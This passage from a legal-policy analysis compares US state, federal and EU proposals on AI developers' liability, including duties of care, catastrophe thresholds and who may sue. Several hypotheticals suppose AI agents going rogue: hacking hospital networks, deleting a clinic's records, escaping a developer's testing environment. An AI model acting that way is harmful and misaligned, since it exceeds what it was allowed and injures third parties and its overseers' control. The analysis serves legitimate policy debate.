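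The wording on psychological harm is less clear. It covers mental anguish, emotional distress, and distortion of a person's behavior "that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". If the "highly offensive" condition applies to all three, trivial upsets don't count. But a court could apply it only to distorted behavior, and then ordinary distress might be enough.

The bill also applies to companies of any size. Its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that uses algorithms or statistical models to make or assist predictions, recommendations or decisions. That probably includes a bank's credit-scoring formula and an email spam filter. Someone who writes such a program for personal use is a developer under the bill, whereas SB 53's main duties apply only to large companies.

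An injured person could bring four kinds of claim against a developer:

- negligent design, if the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system;
- failure to warn, if the developer did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings;
- breach of express warranty, if the system did not live up to a specific promise the developer made about it;
- strict liability, if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, even if the developer had taken every possible care.

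Only negligent design and failure to warn involve a duty of care, so the bill goes further than a broad duty would. Some objections to the bill are objections to strict liability.

In a design case, the claimant must prove that the developer could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and that the system was not reasonably safe without it. A claimant does not need to identify an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Courts could also infer a defect from the incident itself if defects ordinarily cause incidents of that kind. That would help people who sue over large models, because even the developer often can't say which part of a model produced a harmful answer. The definition of design includes unexpected skills and behaviors, so a developer would have trouble arguing that an unplanned dangerous ability was not part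 of the design.

A claimant who alleges a failure to warn must show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it from the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers need not warn of obvious risks, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18.

Under the bill, injured individuals could sue in federal court, alone or as a class, and so could state attorneys general and the US Attorney General. Companies may not be able to. The bill's heading on developer liability refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who may sue includes only individuals and attorneys general. A company whose records an AI system erased might have to sue under state law or persuade an attorney general to take the case.

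The bill also deals with developers that are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. A deployer, such as a hospital that runs a chatbot on another company's model, is normally liable only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer may have to pay in its place and can then try to recover the money. The bill would bar developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over an earlier injury. States could still adopt stronger protections.

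### Blackburn's duty to chatbot users

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drafted the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a bill of nearly 300 pages that also deals with copyright, data centers and political bias. Title I contains a general duty of care. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes this as a duty on AI developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", which suggests that every AI developer would owe it.

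The draft is narrower than that summary because Title I binds only chatbot developers. Two law firms read it this way. Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) describes a duty to take reasonable care in designing, developing and operating a chatbot to prevent reasonably foreseeable harms to its users. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) also describes it as a chatbot duty. A company whose model screens job applicants or steers a forklift would apparently have no duty under Title I.

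The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would enforce the duty along with attorneys general and write rules on minimum safeguards. Injured people would instead sue under Title VII, which creates the same four kinds of claim as the AI LEAD Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg, Title VII covers property damage and physical, financial, reputational and psychological injury. Other parts of the draft would protect minors by banning AI companions for them and placing a separate duty of care on online platforms.

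Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft deals with catastrophes separately, in Title VI. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part in an evaluation program at the Department of Energy, which would study the likelihood of events such as loss of control or an adversary's use of a model as a weapon. They could not deploy a system until they had met the program's requirements, and Barnes & Thornburg put the fine for not taking part at $1 million a day or more. These terms closely resemble those of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. An outline her office published in December 2025 also required large frontier developers to have protocols for managing catastrophic risk, but the March summary does not. Title VI would let the government collect information and block deployment by developers that refuse to cooperate, while the draft's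 duty of care concerns chatbot users.

The evaluation program drew some of the sharpest criticism. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) notes that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Intruders broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and the think tank argues that a federal store of weights would attract more of them. It would prefer voluntary testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already works with the leading developers. The security risk is a serious objection to how the program collects information, but it does not bear on the draft's duty of care.

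### Agents and the people who never used them

An AI agent carries out tasks on its own by operating software, websites and accounts, so it can harm people who have nothing to do with it. Suppose a traveler's agent crashes a small hotel's booking system for a weekend while searching for cheap rooms. The hotel did not choose the agent, agree to its terms of service or see any warning, so a duty that protects only users would not help it.

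Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act) for cases of this kind. She released it as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would clarify developers' liability for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue. The final bill's reach will depend heavily on whether it counts purely financial loss, since an agent is more likely to delete data or spend money than to physically injure someone.

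About a week earlier, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a narrower bill. It would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

Developers might argue that the agent, not the company, decided to do the damage. Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), a template for legislators from an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, provides that a model cannot be a legal person and that "acted on its own" is never a defense. The developer counts as the manufacturer unless someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Under the template, courts can hold developers, distributors and deployers liable together, with each one's share depending on its contribution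 to the harm. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, usually removes the deployer from the case if the developer is in court and can pay.

### Injuries the broad proposals leave out

A swindler might use a chatbot to write convincing letters and cheat a retired teacher out of $60,000. If the teacher never used the chatbot, Title I of Blackburn's draft offers no protection. The AI LEAD Act might, because any person can bring a claim and financial injury counts. The teacher would still have to identify a reasonable alternative design and show that the developer's carelessness was a proximate cause of the loss, even though a criminal's actions came between the two. The CLAIM Act would probably help only if the chatbot had acted as an agent, for example by sending the letters and collecting the money itself.

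The AI LEAD Act also has a gap for unreleased models. Its rules on alternative designs and strict liability depend on the product's condition at the time of sale or distribution. If a model escapes from its developer's own testing environment and damages a hospital's network, the developer could use this wording to argue that it had not yet sold or distributed anything, though courts might reject that argument.

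Like ordinary negligence law, the AI LEAD Act makes a developer liable for an unsafe system only after an injury. Because the Act allows injunctions only for violations, an attorney general could not go to court over a near miss, which SB 1047 would have allowed.

| Proposal | Harms covered | Who is protected | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Physical, property, financial, reputational and psychological | Anyone, though companies may be unable to sue for themselves | Individuals, classes, attorneys general |
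| Blackburn draft, Title I | Reasonably foreseeable harms | Chatbot users | FTC and attorneys general |
| Blackburn draft, Title VI | Loss of control, weaponization and similar incidents | The public | Federal government, through the evaluation program and fines |
| Blackburn draft, Title VII | Much the same as the AI LEAD Act | People whom AI systems injure | Private parties and attorneys general |
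| CLAIM Act | Harm that AI agents cause | Third parties in particular | Injured people |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hacking by AI agents | Hacking victims | Criminal and civil courts |

### The comparison with coffee pots and toy cars

Supporters of these bills most often argue that other companies already owe the same duty. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn (2026) lists airlines, restaurants, theme parks, pharmacies and the makers of coffee pots, all of which must prevent foreseeable harm to their customers. She adds, "The one exception: Big Tech." Hawley gave the example of a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the manufacturer. He asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" (Sheridan Express, *Hawley Bill Would Allow Americans to Sue AI Companies for Liability*, 2025). The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, proposed by the privacy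 group EPIC and two other consumer and child-safety organizations, compares chatbots to phone chargers that start fires and airbags that fail to open.

Blackburn overstates the exception. Negligence law does not exempt AI companies, and parents have sued chatbot developers under it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* argues more carefully that the duty follows from long-standing negligence and product liability principles and that Congress should write it into a statute. On this view, a statute would mostly remove doubts, such as whether software counts as a product. It might also address Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for material other people post. Blackburn's draft would repeal Section 230 after two years.

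The comparison works better as an argument against thresholds. Few people would accept a rule that held a carmaker responsible for faulty brakes only if they killed more than 50 people in one crash. A legislature that writes such a rule for AI developers has to explain what makes them different. Supporters of a narrow duty answer that their statutes add early government intervention on top of ordinary liability. That answer fails where the threshold limits liability, as it would if a legislature barred all suits against developers over smaller incidents.

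The same comparison raises the question of why Congress, rather than the states, should create the duty. State law mainly governs a coffee-pot maker's liability. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that federal courts have applied state law in product cases since a 1938 Supreme Court decision, and it calls a freestanding federal claim a departure from American legal tradition. The obvious reason for a federal duty is uniformity, since a model released in one state is available in all of them. But the AI LEAD Act lets states add stronger rules, so developers would still face requirements that differ by state.

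### Injuries that happen one at a time

Durbin and Hawley's bill includes a finding that several teenagers died after a chatbot exploited them. Each of those deaths was a separate event, and none would have come near the threshold in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Separate harms like these can add up to a great deal of harm because so many people use chatbots. Tech Policy Press reports that almost 30 percent of American teenagers use one daily and that one in five turn to chatbots for mental health advice.

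Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and a design flaw contributes to one death a year for every 5 million of them. The flaw would contribute to 100 deaths a year, about twice the number in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But each death would be a separate incident, so the flaw would never meet that definition. A developer that looked only for catastrophic risks could leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely.

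This is perhaps the best argument for a broad duty, and it does not depend on how likely catastrophes are. Its practical weakness is that causation is hard to prove in individual cases. Among 500 million people, many will die by suicide or take the wrong dose of a drug whether or not they use a chatbot. A statistician with the developer's records might be able to show that the flaw caused about 100 extra deaths, but each family would still have to prove that its own relative's death was one of them. Records of the conversations will sometimes be enough to prove this. Where they aren't, a family could sue under a broad duty but would have little chance of winning.

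An attorney general may have a stronger case than a private plaintiff, at least when asking a court to order a design change. The state could prove that the flaw had injured some people, then use the overall pattern to show how serious it was. This is a reason for a broad statute to let public officials sue as well as private plaintiffs, as the AI LEAD Act does.

### Harms that nobody has listed yet

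A statute that lists types of catastrophe can include only those its drafters have thought of. The broad bills mostly list injuries instead. People can be killed, defrauded or driven to despair in many new ways, but the injuries stay much the same, so a broad bill such as the AI LEAD Act would not need an amendment each time models gained a new capability.

Recent bills illustrate the problem with legislating one danger at a time. Blackburn's draft has provisions on companion chatbots. Hawley and Murphy wrote a bill on hacking by agents, and Trahan wrote one on agents more generally. If a broad duty had already been in force, injured people could have relied on it in many of these cases while Congress debated the details.

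A broad duty also leaves a gap, because it gives no remedy for a danger that nobody could foresee. But it can cover new harms sooner than a list can. Developers usually see new dangers before legislators do, because they run the tests, read the complaints and know which features are coming next. A duty based on what a careful developer should know would cover a new harm as soon as the evidence reached such a developer, which may be years before a legislature adds that harm to a statute.

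But a drafter worried mainly about unforeseen *kinds* of catastrophe could copy SB 1047's catch-all category and would not need a duty covering everyday harm.

### Why the size of the damage should not excuse the carelessness

Suppose a developer skips a standard test on software that sets doses for hospital pumps, and a fault then kills three patients at a small hospital. If a large hospital network had bought the same software, the fault might have killed 60. The developer was equally careless either way, and supporters of a broad duty see no reason to excuse it in the smaller case.

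Tort law already accounts for the size of a harm when it sets damages. A company that kills 60 people pays many more families than one that kills three. A threshold counts size a second time by using it to decide whether the company owes anything at all. This is a strong argument against thresholds in compensation rules, but a much weaker one against thresholds in a disclosure law like SB 53.

Supporters also expect liability for small injuries to change how companies build their products. Durbin said in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, that letting victims sue would force AI companies to design with safety in mind. The Tech Justice Law Project, which endorsed the bill, argued that strong product liability law makes companies consider safety throughout design and development.

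Whether that works depends partly on the cost of suing. Few people would go to court over a $40 loss, so a company could cause a million such losses and face almost no lawsuits. To address this, the AI LEAD Act allows class actions and lets claimants recover their lawyers' fees. Without such provisions, a duty to prevent small harms would rarely be enforced.

### Whether "foreseeable harm" has a limit

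Foreseeability limits a coffee-pot maker's duty because people do only a few things with coffee pots. It limits an AI developer's duty much less, because a model can answer questions on any subject and the developer can foresee harms as different as a tax penalty and a broken marriage. The AI LEAD Act widens the range of covered harms further by including emotional distress and, in strict liability cases, foreseeable misuse.

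*AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the "vague language and broad scope" of Blackburn's chatbot duty would expose developers to legal risks that are hard to predict. It traces the duty's wording to the Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill. Fox Rothschild also calls the duty vague but thinks the FTC's rules on minimum safeguards would help.

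Under Hand's formula, a duty of care requires a developer to take only those precautions whose burden is less than the expected harm they would prevent. The objection would be decisive if the developer had to prevent every harm it could foresee, because it could then comply only by withdrawing the model.

The AI LEAD Act's rule on alternative designs shows how a duty can cover every foreseeable harm without making developers liable for all of them. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about plans for suicide over several weeks, and the chatbot continues a role-play. The developer could have built it to stop the role-play and direct the teenager to a crisis line. That would cost little and interrupt few harmless conversations, so a claim for negligent design would be plausible. Suppose instead that an adult becomes distressed after the chatbot accurately explains how a cancer is likely to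 progress. The developer could prevent the distress only by having the chatbot avoid the subject, which would make it useless to patients who want to know. A claim should fail in this case, even though the distress was as foreseeable as the harm to the teenager.

Under this rule, the claimant bears the burden of proof. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, by Public Knowledge, a group that promotes open access to technology, mistakenly warns that developers would have to prove that they had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. Public Knowledge may still be right that the bill would hold back useful systems, but the claimant's burden is a reason to expect fewer successful suits than the group fears.

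Reasonableness is a much weaker limit on the bill's strict liability claim, which can succeed even if the developer took all possible care. The claimant must still show that the system was unreasonably dangerous. But the requirement to identify an alternative design refers to the negligence claim, and the bill is unclear about whether it also applies under strict liability. If it doesn't, a claimant who can't identify a better design might sue under strict liability instead. A legislature that wanted reasonableness to set the limit could delete the strict liability claim or extend the alternative-design requirement to it.

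Developers who release their model's weights have particular reason to worry about strict liability. The bill excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but only if the developer did not authorize the change and could not reasonably have anticipated it. People often strip the safeguards from models with public weights. A developer can reasonably anticipate this, so it might remain liable for what the altered model does.

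Even in a pure negligence case, reasonableness determines who wins, but developers can't learn much from that standard in advance. Government rules would make the duty more definite, but under the AI LEAD Act they would give developers only limited protection. A system that violates an applicable safety rule is automatically defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. If the system complies, the court may consider that but can still find a defect. This approach is common in product liability law and keeps companies from assuming they need only follow the rules, but it also means that rules alone could not fully answer ITIF's complaint.

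The objection is therefore a stronger argument against the claim that a broad duty would be predictable than against the duty itself. Although supporters can show that a careful developer would not owe money for every foreseeable injury, they can't yet show that the developer would know beforehand which ones it would have to pay for.

### Liability bills after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January. They are preparing bills on independent testing of advanced AI systems, stronger consumer protections and companies' responsibility for harm, but have not settled on a particular bill, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

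If the AI LEAD Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and a member would have to reintroduce it. Durbin did not run for re-election, so another Democrat would have to take the lead. Blackburn and Trahan released their proposals as discussion drafts, which have no formal standing until a member introduces them.

President Trump generally opposes regulation, but it is unclear whether he would oppose a liability bill. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the White House wanted lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, although experts warned that American law might not cover agents that go rogue. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expected the policy to lead to disputes over who pays. A president who wants to rely on lawsuits has some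 reason to support a bill that makes them workable, but he may only want courts to apply existing law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) said that Hawley's call for new AI regulations, including liability for agents' attacks, put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

Democrats will probably need Republican votes, since most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes. Liability may be one of the easier subjects for winning those votes. Hawley has written bills with both Durbin and Murphy, and Blackburn's draft won support from child-safety campaigners, the recording and film industries, and groups concerned about AI risk. A broad bill can attract supporters who care little about pandemics or loss of control.

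A broad bill can also attract more opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation attacked Blackburn's draft over copyright, compulsory evaluation and liability, and Barnes & Thornburg reported doubts that Congress could assemble a coalition around so many subjects. Democrats may prefer separate bills. On the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act, Senator Maria Cantwell presented her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If Congress takes up both, it could consider a liability bill for people injured by AI agents before deciding how to define a catastrophe.

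## Proposals that set different rules for catastrophic and ordinary harm

A legislature can write one rule for catastrophes and another for everyday harms, and lawmakers in Illinois, Congress and the European Union have all tried versions of this. Most versions add obligations for catastrophic risks and leave ordinary liability unchanged. One Illinois bill would instead have reduced a developer's liability once the harm became large enough.

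### OpenAI's choice in Illinois

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. The bill would shield developers from negligence claims over critical harms, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, if they have published a safety protocol and transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes this as a shift for the company, which had mostly opposed bills that would restrict it.

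The conditions for the shield are fairly easy to meet. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires a "high-level summary" of how the developer tests for critical harms, what it does to reduce them, and whether it uses outside evaluators, but it doesn't require the tests to be good or the safeguards to be adequate. The developer has to follow its protocol before release, but the shield doesn't depend on what it does afterwards. A company that promised to monitor its model for attacks and stopped after six months might keep its protection, unless a court found that stopping was reckless. A developer can skip both documents if it doesn't reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated.

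A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework would count too. If a court found California's SB 53 substantially similar, developers that already complied with it could get the Illinois shield without new safety work.

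Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that an OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This exaggerates, since the bill leaves liability for smaller harms untouched, but it is close to the truth for the largest harms.

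Two law professors also criticized the bill. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with lawmakers on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that developers would get nearly complete protection in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University objected to making victims prove intent or recklessness, because liability for highly dangerous activities usually doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. Lior's comparison assumes that frontier AI belongs in the same class as activities such as blasting, and courts have not settled that question. But the bill would also hold developers to a lower standard than ordinary negligence law does.

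In a Wired report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as Wisor described it, did not mention the conditions that SB 3444 attached to the exemption, so the poll is weak evidence of public opinion on the bill. The bill did not advance. The Illinois General Assembly's record lists three extensions of the committee deadline but no vote.

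### Anthropic's choice in Illinois

Anthropic backed SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also a Democrat, sponsored. As introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, the bill would require companies to publish plans and report incidents, and only the attorney general could seek penalties. A parent would get no compensation under it, and a company that followed its rules would owe no penalty even if its chatbot injured a child. Munis reports that the bill would hold developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, but the introduced version does not do this.

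The bill treats catastrophes much more strictly than injuries to children. A frontier developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue could not use or deploy a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, which the bill defines almost exactly as SB 53 does. The developer's safety plan would have to be good enough to prevent such a risk if carried out successfully. The developer would also have to hire an outside auditor every year and, every three months, send the attorney general a summary of risks from its internal use of models. These rules are close to a narrow duty of care and also cover models that the developer has not released.

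Under the bill, a large chatbot provider would have to explain how it assesses and reduces risks to children, publish its results, and report any death or bodily injury within 15 days. But the bill sets no standard for how safe the chatbot must be, so a provider could comply by truthfully publishing a poor plan and following it. The maximum penalty is $50,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for a frontier developer.

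The child safety provisions also have a gap that the drafters probably did not intend. The bill defines a child safety risk as a risk from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operates. A companion app with 2 million users and $30 million in revenue that rents its model from another company would qualify as a large chatbot provider, but under this definition it would have no child safety risks to assess or report.

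PolicyRisk's legislative tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Safety*, lists SB 3261 as still in committee. In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed another Edly-Allen bill, SB 315, which covers catastrophic risk. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition said SB 315 "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* says injured individuals cannot sue under the new law.

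Edly-Allen had put compensation in a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), or SB 3590. It would let people sue AI developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product, without limiting those claims to children or to catastrophes. Together, SB 315 and SB 3590 would come much closer than SB 3261 to covering both catastrophic and ordinary harm.

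### Audits in one federal bill and lawsuits in another

Representative Lori Trahan has split the subject the same way between two bills in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, covers only catastrophic risk. Her CLAIM Act covers compensation for people harmed by AI agents.

The FRONTIER Act increases a company's obligations with its size. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version has three levels:

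- any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report on each new model and report critical safety incidents;
- a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an independent audit each year;
- a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

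A violation can cost up to $1 million a day. If a verification organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full one. The company can demand a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order. Anthropic's later draft would have required the department to persuade a judge first.

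SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act also counts a model's help with a "cyber weapon", so it would cover a criminal who used a model to write software that shut down a power grid, if the damage was large enough.

The summary mentions neither a right for injured people to sue nor a liability shield. It says the bill would preserve generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary negligence law. According to a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would preempt state law only on the catastrophic-risk subjects it regulates, and states would keep their authority over child safety and consumer protection. A family could therefore sue over a death caused by a developer's model, regardless of how many other people died.

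Separating the two subjects lets legislators agree on audits for pandemic risk without first settling whether a chatbot company should pay for emotional distress. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and one of them, Scott Peters, praised it as a "targeted bill" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But Congress could pass one bill and neglect the other. If only the FRONTIER Act became law, everyday harms would remain subject to whatever rules apply now.

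The two bills could also affect each other in court. A developer might use a favorable assessment to argue that it had been careful, but an assessment of catastrophic risk would be poor evidence about a flaw that led to pensioners being defrauded. Claimants might want the same reports to prove carelessness. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), the bill would exempt the reports from public-records requests, so a claimant would probably have to ask a court to order their release.

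The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). This omission is serious because a company's employees may be the only people who know of the risks the law covers. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the size thresholds but not lower them, so the department could not extend the rules to a small company whose cheap model turned out to be dangerous.

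The bill went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19 and said the full text would follow, so the next Congress may start from a different text.

### Two European laws that can apply to the same accident

The European Union has also split the subject between two laws, both adopted in 2024. The AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and the revised Product Liability Directive sets out when a manufacturer must compensate someone injured by a defective product.

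The AI Act calls large-scale danger "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

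This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The code of practice that accompanies the Act names four risks that developers must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The inclusion of harmful manipulation shows how far the European concept differs from an American "catastrophic risk". SB 53's single-incident test leaves out separate suicides among a chatbot's users, but these might well count as a systemic risk in Europe, where the definition depends on how widely the harm can spread.

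The Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It imposes strict liability, so the injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. It covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health;
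- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that people use only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work.

The 1985 directive did not cover property damage below €500, in order to avoid too many lawsuits over small losses. The revised directive has no minimum, so if a faulty AI heating controller ruins a €300 carpet, the owner can claim the full €300.

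EU lawmakers also removed a limit on liability for large-scale harm. The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect at €70 million or more, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. The revised directive does not allow such caps, so the EU has moved in the opposite direction from SB 3444.

The directive is still much narrower than a duty covering every foreseeable harm. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy. If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs a shopkeeper €20,000, the shopkeeper has no claim under the directive. If an AI agent wipes a freelance photographer's laptop, the photographer can claim for family pictures but not for a client's wedding album. National law may fill some of these gaps. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make carelessness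 easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

Nothing in either law prevents both from applying to the same accident. If a defective model enabled an accident that killed 500 people, the Commission could fine the developer for ignoring a systemic risk, and each victim's family could seek compensation. A violation of the AI Act might help the families' claims, because the directive presumes that a product is defective when it fails to meet a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of injury. Courts have not yet decided whether the AI Act's duties on systemic risk count as such rules.

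### Limits by type and not by size

Some legislators avoid setting a numerical threshold for harm by choosing one type of harm or product and covering injuries of every size within it.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking by those agents, whether an agent stole $3,000 from a bakery or shut down a hospital. Senators who favor such liability argue that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

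Advocates of a chatbot duty of care limit the duty by product. In November 2026, Tech Policy Press urged Congress to adopt such a duty. Illinois state senator Sue Rezin, a Republican, had already proposed making companies liable for any physical or monetary damage that their chatbots cause, according to a local news report that Miller quotes. Her bill would also require parental consent for children to use chatbots. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill uses limits based on both product and severity of harm, combining a chatbot duty with a separate title on catastrophic risks.

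A law that Colorado passed in 2024 originally required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. These were systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The law set no minimum loss, so it could cover a single unfair rejection. Only the attorney general could enforce it. If a company carried out the required assessments and disclosures, the law presumed that it had taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut this with evidence. Lawmakers postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, and in 2026 they considered replacing the duty of care with lighter rules on notice and explanation.

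Under a limit by type, one more victim does not change which rule applies, but there are disputes about which category a case belongs in. Suppose an AI agent deletes a dental clinic's appointment records. If the agent broke into the clinic's system, the Hawley–Murphy bill would presumably apply. If the clinic had given the agent a password and the agent misunderstood an instruction, the bill probably would not apply, although the clinic lost the same records. A model that gives a dangerous drug dose in a chat window would fall under a chatbot duty, while the same model inside a hospital's prescribing software might not. Colorado's original law would have covered a loan program that rejected applicants because of their race, but not one that rejected them at random because of a programming error.

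Limits by type are sometimes easier to defend than a numerical threshold. Discrimination is a different wrong from a random error, and a legislature may have good reasons to treat it more strictly. It is harder to explain why the 51st victim of an accident should matter more than the 50th. Limits by type are weakest when they depend on how a company packages its model, because the company can change the packaging.

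### Just below and just above the line

To compare these arrangements, consider how each would apply to the same accident. An AI agent, acting without supervision, breaks into a hospital network and disables equipment. In one version 40 patients die, and in the other 120 die. In both, the developer was careless but not reckless.

| Arrangement | Obligations before the accident | Families' claims if 40 people die | Families' claims if 120 people die |
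|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | None that are compulsory | Negligence and other existing law | None, if the developer met the shield's conditions |
| SB 3261 | Ban on use or deployment at unreasonable catastrophic risk; audits; reports | Existing law | Existing law |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports, audits and possible emergency orders | Existing law, and the CLAIM Act if Congress passes it | Same as for 40 |
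| EU laws | Testing and reduction of systemic risks | Compensation if the product was defective | Same as for 40, with no cap |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | None reported | Civil liability for hacking | Same as for 40 |

Only SB 3444 entitles victims' families to less when more people die. In SB 3261 and the FRONTIER Act, the threshold determines which risks a company has to assess in advance. A drawback of this threshold is that a company might neglect a risk it expected to kill at most 40 people, but it would still have to pay if those people died. The threshold matters less when the rule for catastrophes adds to ordinary liability than when it replaces that liability.

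SB 3444's threshold would also reverse what each side in a lawsuit usually tries to prove about the scale of an accident. To qualify for the shield, the developer would want to show that at least 100 people had died or suffered serious injuries, while the families would want to show a lower total. The bill doesn't define "serious injury", so the developer might try to count survivors with severe psychological trauma. A family that sued when the count was 97 could lose its case a month later because three more patients had died.

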